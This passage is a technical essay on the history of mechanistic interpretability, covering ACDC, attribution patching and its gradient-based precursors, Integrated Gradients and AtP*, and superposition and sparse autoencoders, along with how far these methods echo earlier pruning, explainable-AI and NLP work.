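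Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, the 2019 score for ranking heads and the 2021 method of subnetwork probing. They cited both and adapted them to the new purpose. They extended the head score to other components, and for subnetwork probing they dropped the linear probe and trained the mask to match the full model's output. In both methods, they replaced removed activations with ones from corrupted prompts instead of zeros.

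They then measured how well each method identified the connections in published circuits. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve. The table gives results for two error measures, KL divergence and a measure specific to each task, such as the logit difference between the two names. In the docstring task, a small model completes the description of a Python function.

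| Task | Error measure | ACDC | Head-importance score | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Indirect object | Task-specific | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Greater than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Greater than | Task-specific | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Docstring | Task-specific | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |

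With KL divergence, ACDC scored highest on all three tasks, but with the task-specific measure, both older methods beat it on two of them. The head score also beat ACDC on the indirect-object task, by 0.792 to 0.539, when Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros. They called the overall comparison between ACDC and subnetwork probing mixed. They also warned that the published circuits are an imperfect standard, since these may include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

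This is clear evidence that mechanistic researchers borrowed from NLP and acknowledged it. The older methods were useful competitors, and the adaptation improved one of them. On the docstring task, subnetwork probing scored 0.428 when it replaced activations with zeros and 0.937 when Conmy and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts instead.

### Is a circuit just a compressed network?

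Casper, who classed such searches as network compression, also warned that a small subnetwork can perform a task without revealing how the original network does it. He cited a 2020 study in which Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues searched an image classifier with random weights for a good subnetwork, without changing any weights. They found one that classified images about as well as a trained network of moderate size. The random network had no mechanism for recognising images to uncover, so the search must have created the ability.

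When a commenter asked why such a subnetwork wouldn't generalise, Casper answered that it might, but said that a subnetwork may do something in isolation that it doesn't do inside the full network.

He is right that the procedures are closely related. ACDC deletes connections while trying to preserve the output, and two competing methods came directly from research on pruning and finding subnetworks. Conmy and colleagues replied that their goal is different, since they want to find the parts a model uses and their method usually makes the network slower. But having that goal doesn't guarantee that the search finds those parts.

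Conmy and colleagues also tested for the problem Casper described by running the searches on copies of a model with scrambled weights, where no real circuit for the task should exist. All the methods matched the trained model's output much better than the scrambled model's. But when activations were replaced with zeros, both older methods could still find subnetworks that worked fairly well in the scrambled model, and subnetwork probing could do so to some extent even when the replacements were corrupted activations. They concluded that the older methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist. They cited Ramanujan and colleagues, and thanked Casper for comments on a draft.

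The completeness test of Wang and colleagues is a more direct answer to the objection, because it compares the circuit with the whole model after the same changes to both. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. That was closer than the full circuit came, so the smaller circuit would have been the better choice for someone who only wanted to compress the model. But it behaved much less like the model when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or whole classes of heads from both the smaller circuit and the model.

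Many researchers still choose between circuits by faithfulness alone, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this can favour the wrong one. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size from four search methods, including ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They think this is partly because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it.

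Their figures probably don't measure that effect alone. The score compares output probabilities while their test compares final answers, and the two can disagree for other reasons. The test also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it doesn't show how the circuit behaves in the intact model. They got better evidence by restoring some of the intact model's signals, which reversed the wrong choice in 96 of 100 cases. They had selected these cases from persistent errors, so the figure doesn't show how often the repair would work in general.

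Casper's warning about small subnetworks therefore has good support, but researchers can address it by testing a circuit within the whole network. A circuit that passes such tests provides evidence about the original model, which a compressed copy may not.

### Is proposing a mechanism program synthesis?

Casper's other argument likened proposing a mechanism to program synthesis or to translating between programming languages. The indirect-object circuit partly fits this description, since Wang and colleagues summarise it as a short program that lists the names, removes any that are repeated, and outputs the one that remains.

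But program synthesis only needs a program that does the job, and several programs can do this one. Another program would find the subject of the last clause and output the other name. Both give "Mary" for the original sentence, and they agree on every sentence of the same form. The task and examples of correct answers alone would not favour one program over the other. Wang and colleagues chose between such explanations by tracing what the heads did. The extra sentences gave some independent support, because a program that looked for the subject of the last clause would still have answered correctly after a second mention of Mary.

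Translation is a closer comparison, since it also starts from the network's weights. But a translator between Python and Java knows what each instruction in the original means, whereas most of the work in circuit analysis is finding out what the parts of a network do. A commenter on Casper's post pointed out that almost any scientific model could count as a synthesised program on this view, including equations for the movement of the stars. The comparison with program synthesis may still suggest useful methods, but it is too broad to show that circuit analysis is the same thing under a new name.

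Mechanistic researchers have already used the connection with programming languages. Two of the networks on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew exactly which circuits ACDC should find. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs.

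Casper's practical concern was that people can't keep proposing explanations by hand as networks and tasks grow. ACDC reduces the work of finding a circuit, but a person still has to work out what each part does, and Conmy and colleagues left automating that step to future research.

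## Attribution patching and gradient-based attribution

Searching for a circuit by hand or with ACDC takes many runs of the model, because activation patching needs a separate run for every component or connection tested. In a large model, this quickly becomes infeasible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, for a single prompt of 1,024 words or word fragments.

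In the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda replaced nearly all of these runs with one gradient calculation. Most saliency maps also rely on gradients, and Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from those methods. Nanda developed the method at Anthropic and gave much of the credit to the team there, which included Olah.

### From a patch to a gradient

Take one activation, a, and let L(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference between two names, when a has a given value and the network recomputes everything after it. If researchers put the corrupted value of a into the clean run, the true effect of the patch is

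effect = L(a_corrupted) − L(a_clean)

Measuring this takes a run of the model. But near a_clean, a straight line with the same slope approximates L. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

L(a_corrupted) ≈ L(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) · L′(a_clean)

Subtracting L(a_clean) from both sides gives the attribution patching estimate:

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · L′(a_clean)

Here L′ is the gradient of the metric. If the activation has several numbers, researchers multiply each difference by its slope and add the products. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 3) in the corrupted run, and the slopes are 0.5 and −1. The estimate is (−1)(0.5) + (2)(−1) = −2.5, so the patch should lower the logit difference by about 2.5.

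Attribution patching saves computation by using backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, to compute the slopes for all activations in one backward pass. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every possible patch. Nanda calculated that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four.

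He tested the estimate on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. It was close to the true effect for the outputs of single heads and most layers, and it recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. It was poor for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs so far. One of its errors was useful. Activation patching can miss a name mover head because of the backup heads, but the slope is still large, so attribution patching flags the head.

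Nanda recommended the method for finding candidates, which researchers should then check with real patches or a stricter test such as causal scrubbing.

### Gradient × Input inside the network

If researchers replace the activation with zero instead of a corrupted value, the estimate becomes

effect ≈ −a_clean · L′(a_clean)

Apart from the sign, this is Gradient × Input, a standard rule for explaining predictions that multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. The sign differs because patching measures the effect of removing the activation, while Gradient × Input measures the pixel's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains the rule by comparison with a linear model, where people multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction.

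Nanda's "attention attribution" multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which he called a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero. It needs no corrupted prompt and quickly identified many of the important heads in the indirect-object task. But without a contrasting prompt, it may also pick out heads with more general roles, such as recognising that the next word should be a name.

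Applying the calculation to hidden layers instead of pixels wasn't new either. Grad-CAM, a 2016 method, combines a hidden layer's activations with their gradients to mark the regions of a picture that matter to the model's prediction. Nanda credited *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 Distill article with Olah as lead author, with studying attributions to hidden activations for their own sake.

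Pruning researchers had come even closer to attribution patching. In 2019, Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads by the size of the derivative of the error L with respect to m, a mask that multiplies a head's output a. By the chain rule, the derivative of L(m · a) at m = 1 is a · L′(a), which is again activation times gradient. Kramár and colleagues cite this score and credit two earlier pruning papers, from 2016 and 2017, for the idea of using a Taylor expansion.

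The pruning score even turns into attribution patching if the removed head takes its corrupted value instead of zero. The mask then blends the two values, as m · a_clean + (1 − m) · a_corrupted, and the derivative at m = 1 is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · L′(a_clean)

This is the attribution patching estimate with the sign reversed, which doesn't affect a ranking by absolute value. Conmy and colleagues made this change to the head score, so the older pruning method they compared with ACDC had in effect become attribution patching.

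Attribution patching differs from explanations of inputs in an important way, because it estimates the result of a specific experiment that anyone can run to check the estimate. Sundararajan and colleagues considered several tests for explanations of inputs, such as altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls. They concluded that no such test could separate the faults of the explanation method from the faults of the model or the effects of unnatural pictures. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank all the components, then patch the highest-ranked ones to discard false positives. But people who prune networks can make the same kind of check by removing a part and measuring the damage.

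### When the slope is flat

A straight line can be a very bad approximation. Consider the function

f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As a rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. Let the clean value of a be 2 and the corrupted value 0. The true effect of the patch is

f(0) − f(2) = 0 − 1 = −1

but f is flat at 2, so attribution patching gives

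(0 − 2) · f′(2) = −2 · 0 = 0

The activation accounts for the whole change in the output and gets a score of 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to show that gradients are unreliable explanations of inputs. They noted that others had reported the problem in 2016. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same function to show that Gradient × Input also gives 0. Saturation was already a familiar topic by 2020, when *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* studied how it affects integrated gradients, the best-known remedy.

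That remedy is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the example. Instead of the slope at one point, it uses the average slope along a straight path between a baseline and the actual value. In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is ½ and the estimate is

(0 − 2) · ½ = −1

which is correct. For feature i of an input x with baseline x′, the general formula is

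(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores for all the features add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property that the paper calls completeness. Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, usually between 20 and 300. If they use only the point at the end of the path, the formula becomes (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the gradient at x. With an activation in place of the feature and its corrupted value as the baseline, this is attribution patching again, with the sign reversed.

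Integrated Gradients also had a precursor. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that it corresponds to a cost-sharing method that the economists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, two slightly older methods, avoid the flat region differently. They pass the prediction score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe them as replacing the slope at a point with a "discrete gradient", the change in a function's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, this is (0 − 1) / (0 − 2) = ½, which again gives the right answer of −1.

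Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for discrete gradients, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. The objection is weaker in mechanistic research because researchers there expect networks with the same outputs to work differently inside. But a score that depended on irrelevant details of later layers would still mislead them.

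### Nanda's treatment of the problem

In the post that introduced attribution patching, Nanda warned that the linear estimate misses the effect of saturated activations that move from a flat region to a steep one, which is likely with attention weights close to 0 or 1. He also named Integrated Gradients as his favourite gradient method and said that it transfers easily from inputs to the inside of a model, though he had not seen anyone use such methods to approximate patching. He therefore credited the older work, and later researchers used Integrated Gradients to improve attribution patching.

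He also took the gradient in the corrupted run to estimate the effect of inserting clean activations, though he said the method works equally well in the other direction. For the saturated function, the direction matters. Inserting the clean value raises the output by 1, and the estimate is (2 − 0) · f′(0) = 2, which is twice the true effect but large enough for a researcher to notice the activation. Nanda thought this kind of error was much less serious than a score of 0, since a researcher who patches the top candidates will discover an overestimate but won't test a component that seems irrelevant.

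Applying Integrated Gradients to each activation separately is inefficient, because averaging the slope along a path takes several runs, while patching the activation measures its true effect in one. Integrated Gradients saves compute only if the same path serves many activations at once.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each part of the network uses it, also caused problems. Nanda and his colleagues had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the output, where the network is nearly linear. But lengthening the stream without changing its direction has no effect after rescaling, so the slope in that direction is 0. Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant, which is reasonable only if the model doesn't use the rescaling to compute anything. He also warned that the method misses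 cases where two activations have an effect only in combination, though patching them one at a time misses these too.

### Integrated Gradients for circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), extended the method from components to the connections between them. For each connection, edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. It then ranks the connections by the size of the result and keeps a chosen number of the highest-ranked. They reported that it outperformed all existing methods, including ACDC, while using only two forward passes and one backward pass.

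The method can't use the KL divergence, the error measure that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. Syed and colleagues explain that this measure is at its minimum for the unaltered model, so its slope is 0 in every direction and every connection would get a score of 0. They used task-specific measures instead. LeCun, Denker and Solla faced the same difficulty in 1989, because the error of a fully trained network is also close to a minimum. They used second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves upward.

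*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) combines edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients. With one step, the method is identical to edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues tested 2 to 50 steps on three tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a year with a larger number, and a test of gender bias. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on the year task, but larger numbers gave similarly faithful circuits on all three tasks. They chose five steps, which makes the method five times slower than edge attribution patching but still fast.

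Hanna and colleagues credit integrated gradients in their paper and in the name of their method, EAP-IG. They cite the 2017 recommendation of 20 to 300 steps and discuss why they need fewer. One reason they give is that an accurate approximation isn't very important for their purpose. They found that EAP-IG does not estimate the effects of patches accurately, although the circuits it finds reproduce the model's behaviour well.

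This result is surprising, because the saturation example suggests that averaging the slope should correct the estimate. One possible explanation is that a shared path moves many activations at once, while a patch changes only one. The total can then be right even if the individual scores are not.

The improvement was measured in faithfulness, which can favour the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues found this for four search methods, including edge attribution patching and EAP-IG. Integrated Gradients clearly helps researchers find circuits that score well, but there is less evidence that these circuits are closer to the computation the model performs.

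### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues, who included Nanda, kept the single gradient and repaired the places where it fails. They called the result AtP*.

They first dealt with saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from one position in the text with keys from other positions, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights. If a weight is almost 1, a small change in the query hardly affects it, though a large one might. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key, and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network:

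effect ≈ (patched weights − clean weights) · gradient at the clean weights

If f in the earlier example were the softmax step, they would calculate f(0) − f(2) = −1 exactly and multiply the result by the slope of everything after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs. The correction uses the same kind of finite step as DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, but for one operation instead of the whole network.

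Their other repair addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to 0, then average the absolute values of the results. Zeroing a layer's gradient disrupts the cancellation, so the component gets a larger score.

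As evidence for this explanation, they examined three neurons that the repair had recovered. The direct effects of two were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between effects along different indirect routes.

They tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching did much better than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random sets or fixed blocks of components together. Both corrections reduced the number of important components it missed. On the prompt they examined most closely, most of the improvement came from the attention correction. But the full version wasn't always worth the extra computation. For scores averaged over many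 prompts, they recommended only the attention correction for attention heads and the plain method for neurons.

They credited the pruning literature for the formula but cited no paper on Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation or saliency maps, even though Nanda's post had mentioned Integrated Gradients. They also didn't compare their repairs with Integrated Gradients, which was designed to handle saturation. Their second repair takes one backward pass per layer, so in a model with dozens of layers, Integrated Gradients with five steps would have taken less computation. Hanna and colleagues showed in the same month, March 2024, that this approach works for finding circuits, so the missing comparison is probably the main consequence of the omission.

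Later readers can easily miss the connection. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka present attribution patching as a response to how much computation activation patching takes, then describe edge attribution patching and its Integrated Gradients version. They mention neither pruning nor the explanation of inputs when describing the method.

### Three kinds of attribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that this pattern extends beyond gradients. They compare three kinds of research that assign scores to the causes of a model's output:

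- Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, and comes from explainable AI.
- Data attribution scores the examples a model was trained on, and comes from research on the quality and value of data.
- Component attribution scores the internal parts of a model, and comes from mechanistic interpretability.

They argue that the three differ mainly in perspective and share the same techniques. The table gives a selection of the methods they classify.

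| Technique | Feature attribution | Data attribution | Component attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing, path patching, ACDC |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Learned masks | L2X | – | Subnetwork probing |
| First-order gradient | Gradient × Input, Grad-CAM | GradDot | Attribution patching, edge attribution patching |
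| Second-order gradient | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | – |
| Tracing a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Researchers in all three kinds of research have used gradients to avoid experiments that take a lot of compute. For instance, they can measure how much one training example matters by removing it and retraining the model. Influence functions, which come from statistics, use a Taylor expansion to estimate the result without retraining, just as attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it.

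The row on tracing a path is less convincing. The path in Integrated Gradients runs between two values of the input, while the path in path patching is a route through the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions can differ, but Nanda's attribution path patching uses a single gradient, so it belongs in the same row as attribution patching. EAP-IG would have matched Integrated Gradients much better, but the table leaves it out.

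They suggest that researchers could use the empty cells to find new methods, for example by applying second derivatives to components. This example shows how comparing fields can produce ideas, but pruning researchers had already used second derivatives to score individual weights in 1989. A table that included pruning might have filled the cell, or at least shown where to start.

One objection Zhang and colleagues consider is that the three areas have developed well separately and will continue to do so, because each has its own aims and natural comparisons. For instance, researchers can compare findings about input features with models that are interpretable by design, and findings about components with pruning. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a single area, but think a shared view also suggests new research. The history of attribution patching supports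 both sides, since Kramár and colleagues benefited from the comparison with pruning but missed a relevant method from explainable AI.

Zhang and colleagues also respond to an objection from Saphra and Wiegreffe, whom they read as arguing that different communities attach different meanings to attribution. They reply that this agrees with their position, because it treats the differences as matters of definition and not as separate methods. But Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing about the word "mechanistic", and one of the meanings they distinguish requires causal evidence. Researchers can compute two scores with the same formula but check one against interventions more thoroughly than the other.

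The last objection is that the classification doesn't cover every method. Zhang and colleagues agree, and say it covers most of the representative methods. The exceptions they list include sparse autoencoders, which first have to find the parts of a model to score.

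## Superposition, entanglement and sparse autoencoders

Attribution methods score parts of a model that researchers have already chosen, such as attention heads or neurons. A neuron is a poor choice if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who knew exactly how much this neuron contributed to an output wouldn't know which of the four had mattered.

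Mechanistic researchers call such neurons polysemantic. NLP researchers had run into the same problem when they linked neurons to concepts. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the main criticisms of that work and add that the mechanistic community has taken a particular interest in solving it. That community usually explains the problem by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It usually tries to solve the problem with sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for those directions and, like superposition, have precursors.

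### One idea under several names

Casper traced the idea of superposition to 1989, when the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described "distributed coding", in which a group of neurons can represent more items than it has neurons. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote of "entangled" representations, which mix the separate factors behind the data, such as the lighting in a picture and the angle of an object. Casper believed this was the first use of the word in deep learning. By 2022 there was enough research on disentanglement to warrant its own survey.

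The word "superposition" came from language research. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector of a "polysemous" word, which has several meanings, is a superposition of one vector for each meaning. In 2017 Olah and colleagues described neurons that detect several unrelated features, and in 2020 they used the terms "polysemantic" and "superposition" for neural networks more generally.

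According to Casper, the two Olah articles mentioned entanglement research only once, in 2020, without a citation, although "entanglement" was then the more standard term. He found the discussion much more thorough in *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They name Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of, and say that superposition "isn't a novel idea".

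### Do the words mean the same thing?

A layer with two neurons is enough to show where the terms differ. Suppose it represents two features of an object, "red" and "square". Red has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a red object adds 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second. Square has the direction (0.8, −0.6). If an object is red with strength 1 and square with strength 2, the activations are

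1 · (0.6, 0.8) + 2 · (0.8, −0.6) = (2.2, −0.4)

Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled. But the directions are at right angles, because their dot product is 0.6 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.6 = 0. Taking the dot product of the activations with each direction therefore recovers the strengths exactly:

2.2 · 0.6 − 0.4 · 0.8 = 1

2.2 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 2

The layer has two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition, and rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls this kind of mixing of features across neurons "trivial", since rotation doesn't change the underlying geometry.

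Now suppose the same two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer seems to contain negative amounts of two features that are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A ReLU removes it here, but fails when several features are active together:

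| Active features, each with strength 1 | Activations | Recovered strengths after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each appears at half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out as if none were. No rotation can remove this interference, because at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other. The arrangement is useful only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

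To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues divide the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the directions, including its own. In the first example, each feature gets 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 dimension. In the second, each gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ⅔.

Entanglement is a broader term than superposition. Superposition always involves some entanglement, because a layer with more features than neurons must use at least one neuron for several features. Entanglement can also occur without superposition, as the red square shows.

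Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, in a model that must predict the next word from four equally common features, A, B, C and D. The features never occur together, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the second neuron, although it doesn't distinguish A from B. The researchers also report training real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and finding that the neurons were still polysemantic.

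Thorpe's "distributed coding" is ambiguous too. His examples concern four shapes in four colours, or 16 possible objects. A code with one neuron for each object needs 16 neurons. A code with one neuron for each shape and each colour needs eight, and each object activates two of them. A binary code needs only four, since 2⁴ = 16. Olah argues that the eight-neuron code uses composition and the four-neuron code uses superposition, and that the two compete, although people often place these codes on a single scale from local to distributed. A later layer can easily pick out everything red from the eight-neuron code, but generally can't from the four-neuron code. Olah didn't claim to be the first to notice this, and he asked readers for earlier references.

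### How far the charge of renaming holds

The difference between the words matters because the two groups were solving different problems. Disentanglement researchers usually train a generative model so that each dimension of its internal representation corresponds to one factor, such as lighting or rotation, and therefore look for about as many factors as dimensions. Superposition researchers mostly start with a trained model and look for more features than dimensions. A method that gives each factor its own dimension could separate red from square, but not the three features in the second example.

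Casper knew that most research on entanglement studied autoencoders, but he didn't see why that should matter. He has a point about the representations, since Elhage and colleagues themselves suspect that superposition occurs inside generative models and is a major reason why disentanglement is hard. He was also right that the older literature contained relevant warnings. Anthropic designed softmax linear units to line features up with neurons, but they seem to have made some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. Bricken and colleagues note that Mahinpei and colleagues had already found much the same in a somewhat different setting.

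What Elhage and colleagues claimed as new was the demonstration. Their small network takes a list x of n features, compresses it into m numbers with a matrix W, and tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers generate the features, so they know which ones the network ought to represent. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features, as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are often active, but as features become rarer, it starts to store extra ones in overlapping directions. Five equally important features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, and three form the triangle in the example above.

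"Toy Models of Superposition" reports sharp transitions between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. It also links this result to compressed sensing, which studies when a short list of measurements is enough to recover a long list that is mostly zeros. It warns that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

The charge of renaming is strongest against the 2017 and 2020 articles, which introduced their vocabulary with almost no reference to well-known work on a related problem. It is weaker against the 2022 paper, which credits that work and uses "superposition" for something narrower than entanglement. But the mechanistic community did not invent the term or the idea of looking for many overlapping directions. Arora and colleagues had already suggested that word vectors consist of a few "atoms of discourse" in superposition,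 and had used sparse coding to find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues suggested the same approach for other networks, calling it "a relatively standard sparse coding (or dictionary learning) problem". In 2023, Bricken's group at Anthropic carried it out, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

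A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, it turns an activation vector x into a longer list of coefficients c, then uses these to rebuild x:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each row of the matrix M is a direction in the space of activations, which the researchers hope corresponds to one feature. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

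‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds x, and the second is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a chosen number α. Bricken and colleagues use much the same design, but with separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder.

The triangle shows why the second term is necessary. The activation vector (1, 0) equals the first direction, so the coefficients (1, 0, 0) rebuild it perfectly. Because the three directions add up to zero, so do (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2). The three sets of coefficients add up to 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty is smallest for the first, which uses only one feature.

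The penalty also makes the estimated strength too low. For this vector, the loss is (1 − c)² + αc, where c is the first coefficient, and the loss is lowest at c = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the autoencoder would give a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Statisticians have long known that such penalties shrink estimates.

### Sparse coding before language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a loss of this form in the 1990s to study vision. They described small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns from a learned set, and the learned patterns resembled those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists think of neurons as the sparse code for a picture, whereas interpretability researchers treat a network's neurons as the mixture and look for a sparse code behind it.

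The main technical difference is that sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each input, while an autoencoder computes them in one step. Suppose the first two features of the triangle are both active with strength 1, which gives the vector (0.5, 0.87). With a small penalty, sparse coding finds coefficients close to (1, 1, 0). An autoencoder that uses the three directions as M, with b = 0, computes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds the vector at only half its length.

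Bricken and colleagues call the sparse autoencoder a "weak dictionary learning algorithm" and chose it partly because it is weak. They had tried several classic methods, but worried that these might recover features the model can't read. A sparse autoencoder should be about as able to separate features as their model's feed-forward layers, which also apply a linear step and a ReLU. They also chose it because it can be trained on very large datasets.

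NLP researchers had used both methods on word vectors. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn word vectors into longer vectors made mostly of zeros, which people found easier to interpret. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, two years before the mechanistic papers appeared, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer, using all its layers together. Olshausen was one of the inventors of sparse coding.

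Researchers who explain image classifiers also had methods for finding concepts without labels. ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, cuts pictures of one class into segments, records a classifier's activations for each segment and clusters similar activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept, such as the wheels or windows of a police car. ACE then uses the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues to measure how much each concept matters to the prediction. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few learned parts, each in a non-negative amount.

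These methods look different but solve versions of one problem, which is to write each activation vector as a combination of directions from a dictionary. They differ in what they allow:

| Method | Coefficients | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, as in ACE | One coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0 | One average vector for each cluster |
| Principal component analysis | Any numbers | Perpendicular directions, at most one per dimension |
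| Non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT | No negative numbers | No negative numbers, usually few directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | No negative numbers, most of them 0 | Usually more directions than dimensions |

Fel and colleagues made this comparison in another 2023 paper, which presented concept extraction for images as dictionary learning.

### What the 2023 papers cited and what they added

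Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field and describe their own approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues, but they cite none of the work on word vectors, including Arora's, and neither ACE nor CRAFT. Bricken and colleagues credit earlier work on language much more thoroughly. In their related work section, they credit Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun, among others, and state that their decomposition "is not new". They also credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on sparse autoencoders earlier, in a 2022 report. But the section doesn't discuss concept extraction in vision.

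By 2023, a reader of the Anthropic paper could find the precursors in NLP but not those in explainable AI. Vocabulary probably contributed to this, since vision researchers wrote about "concepts" and mechanistic researchers about "features", even when both meant a direction in a layer's activations that a person could describe.

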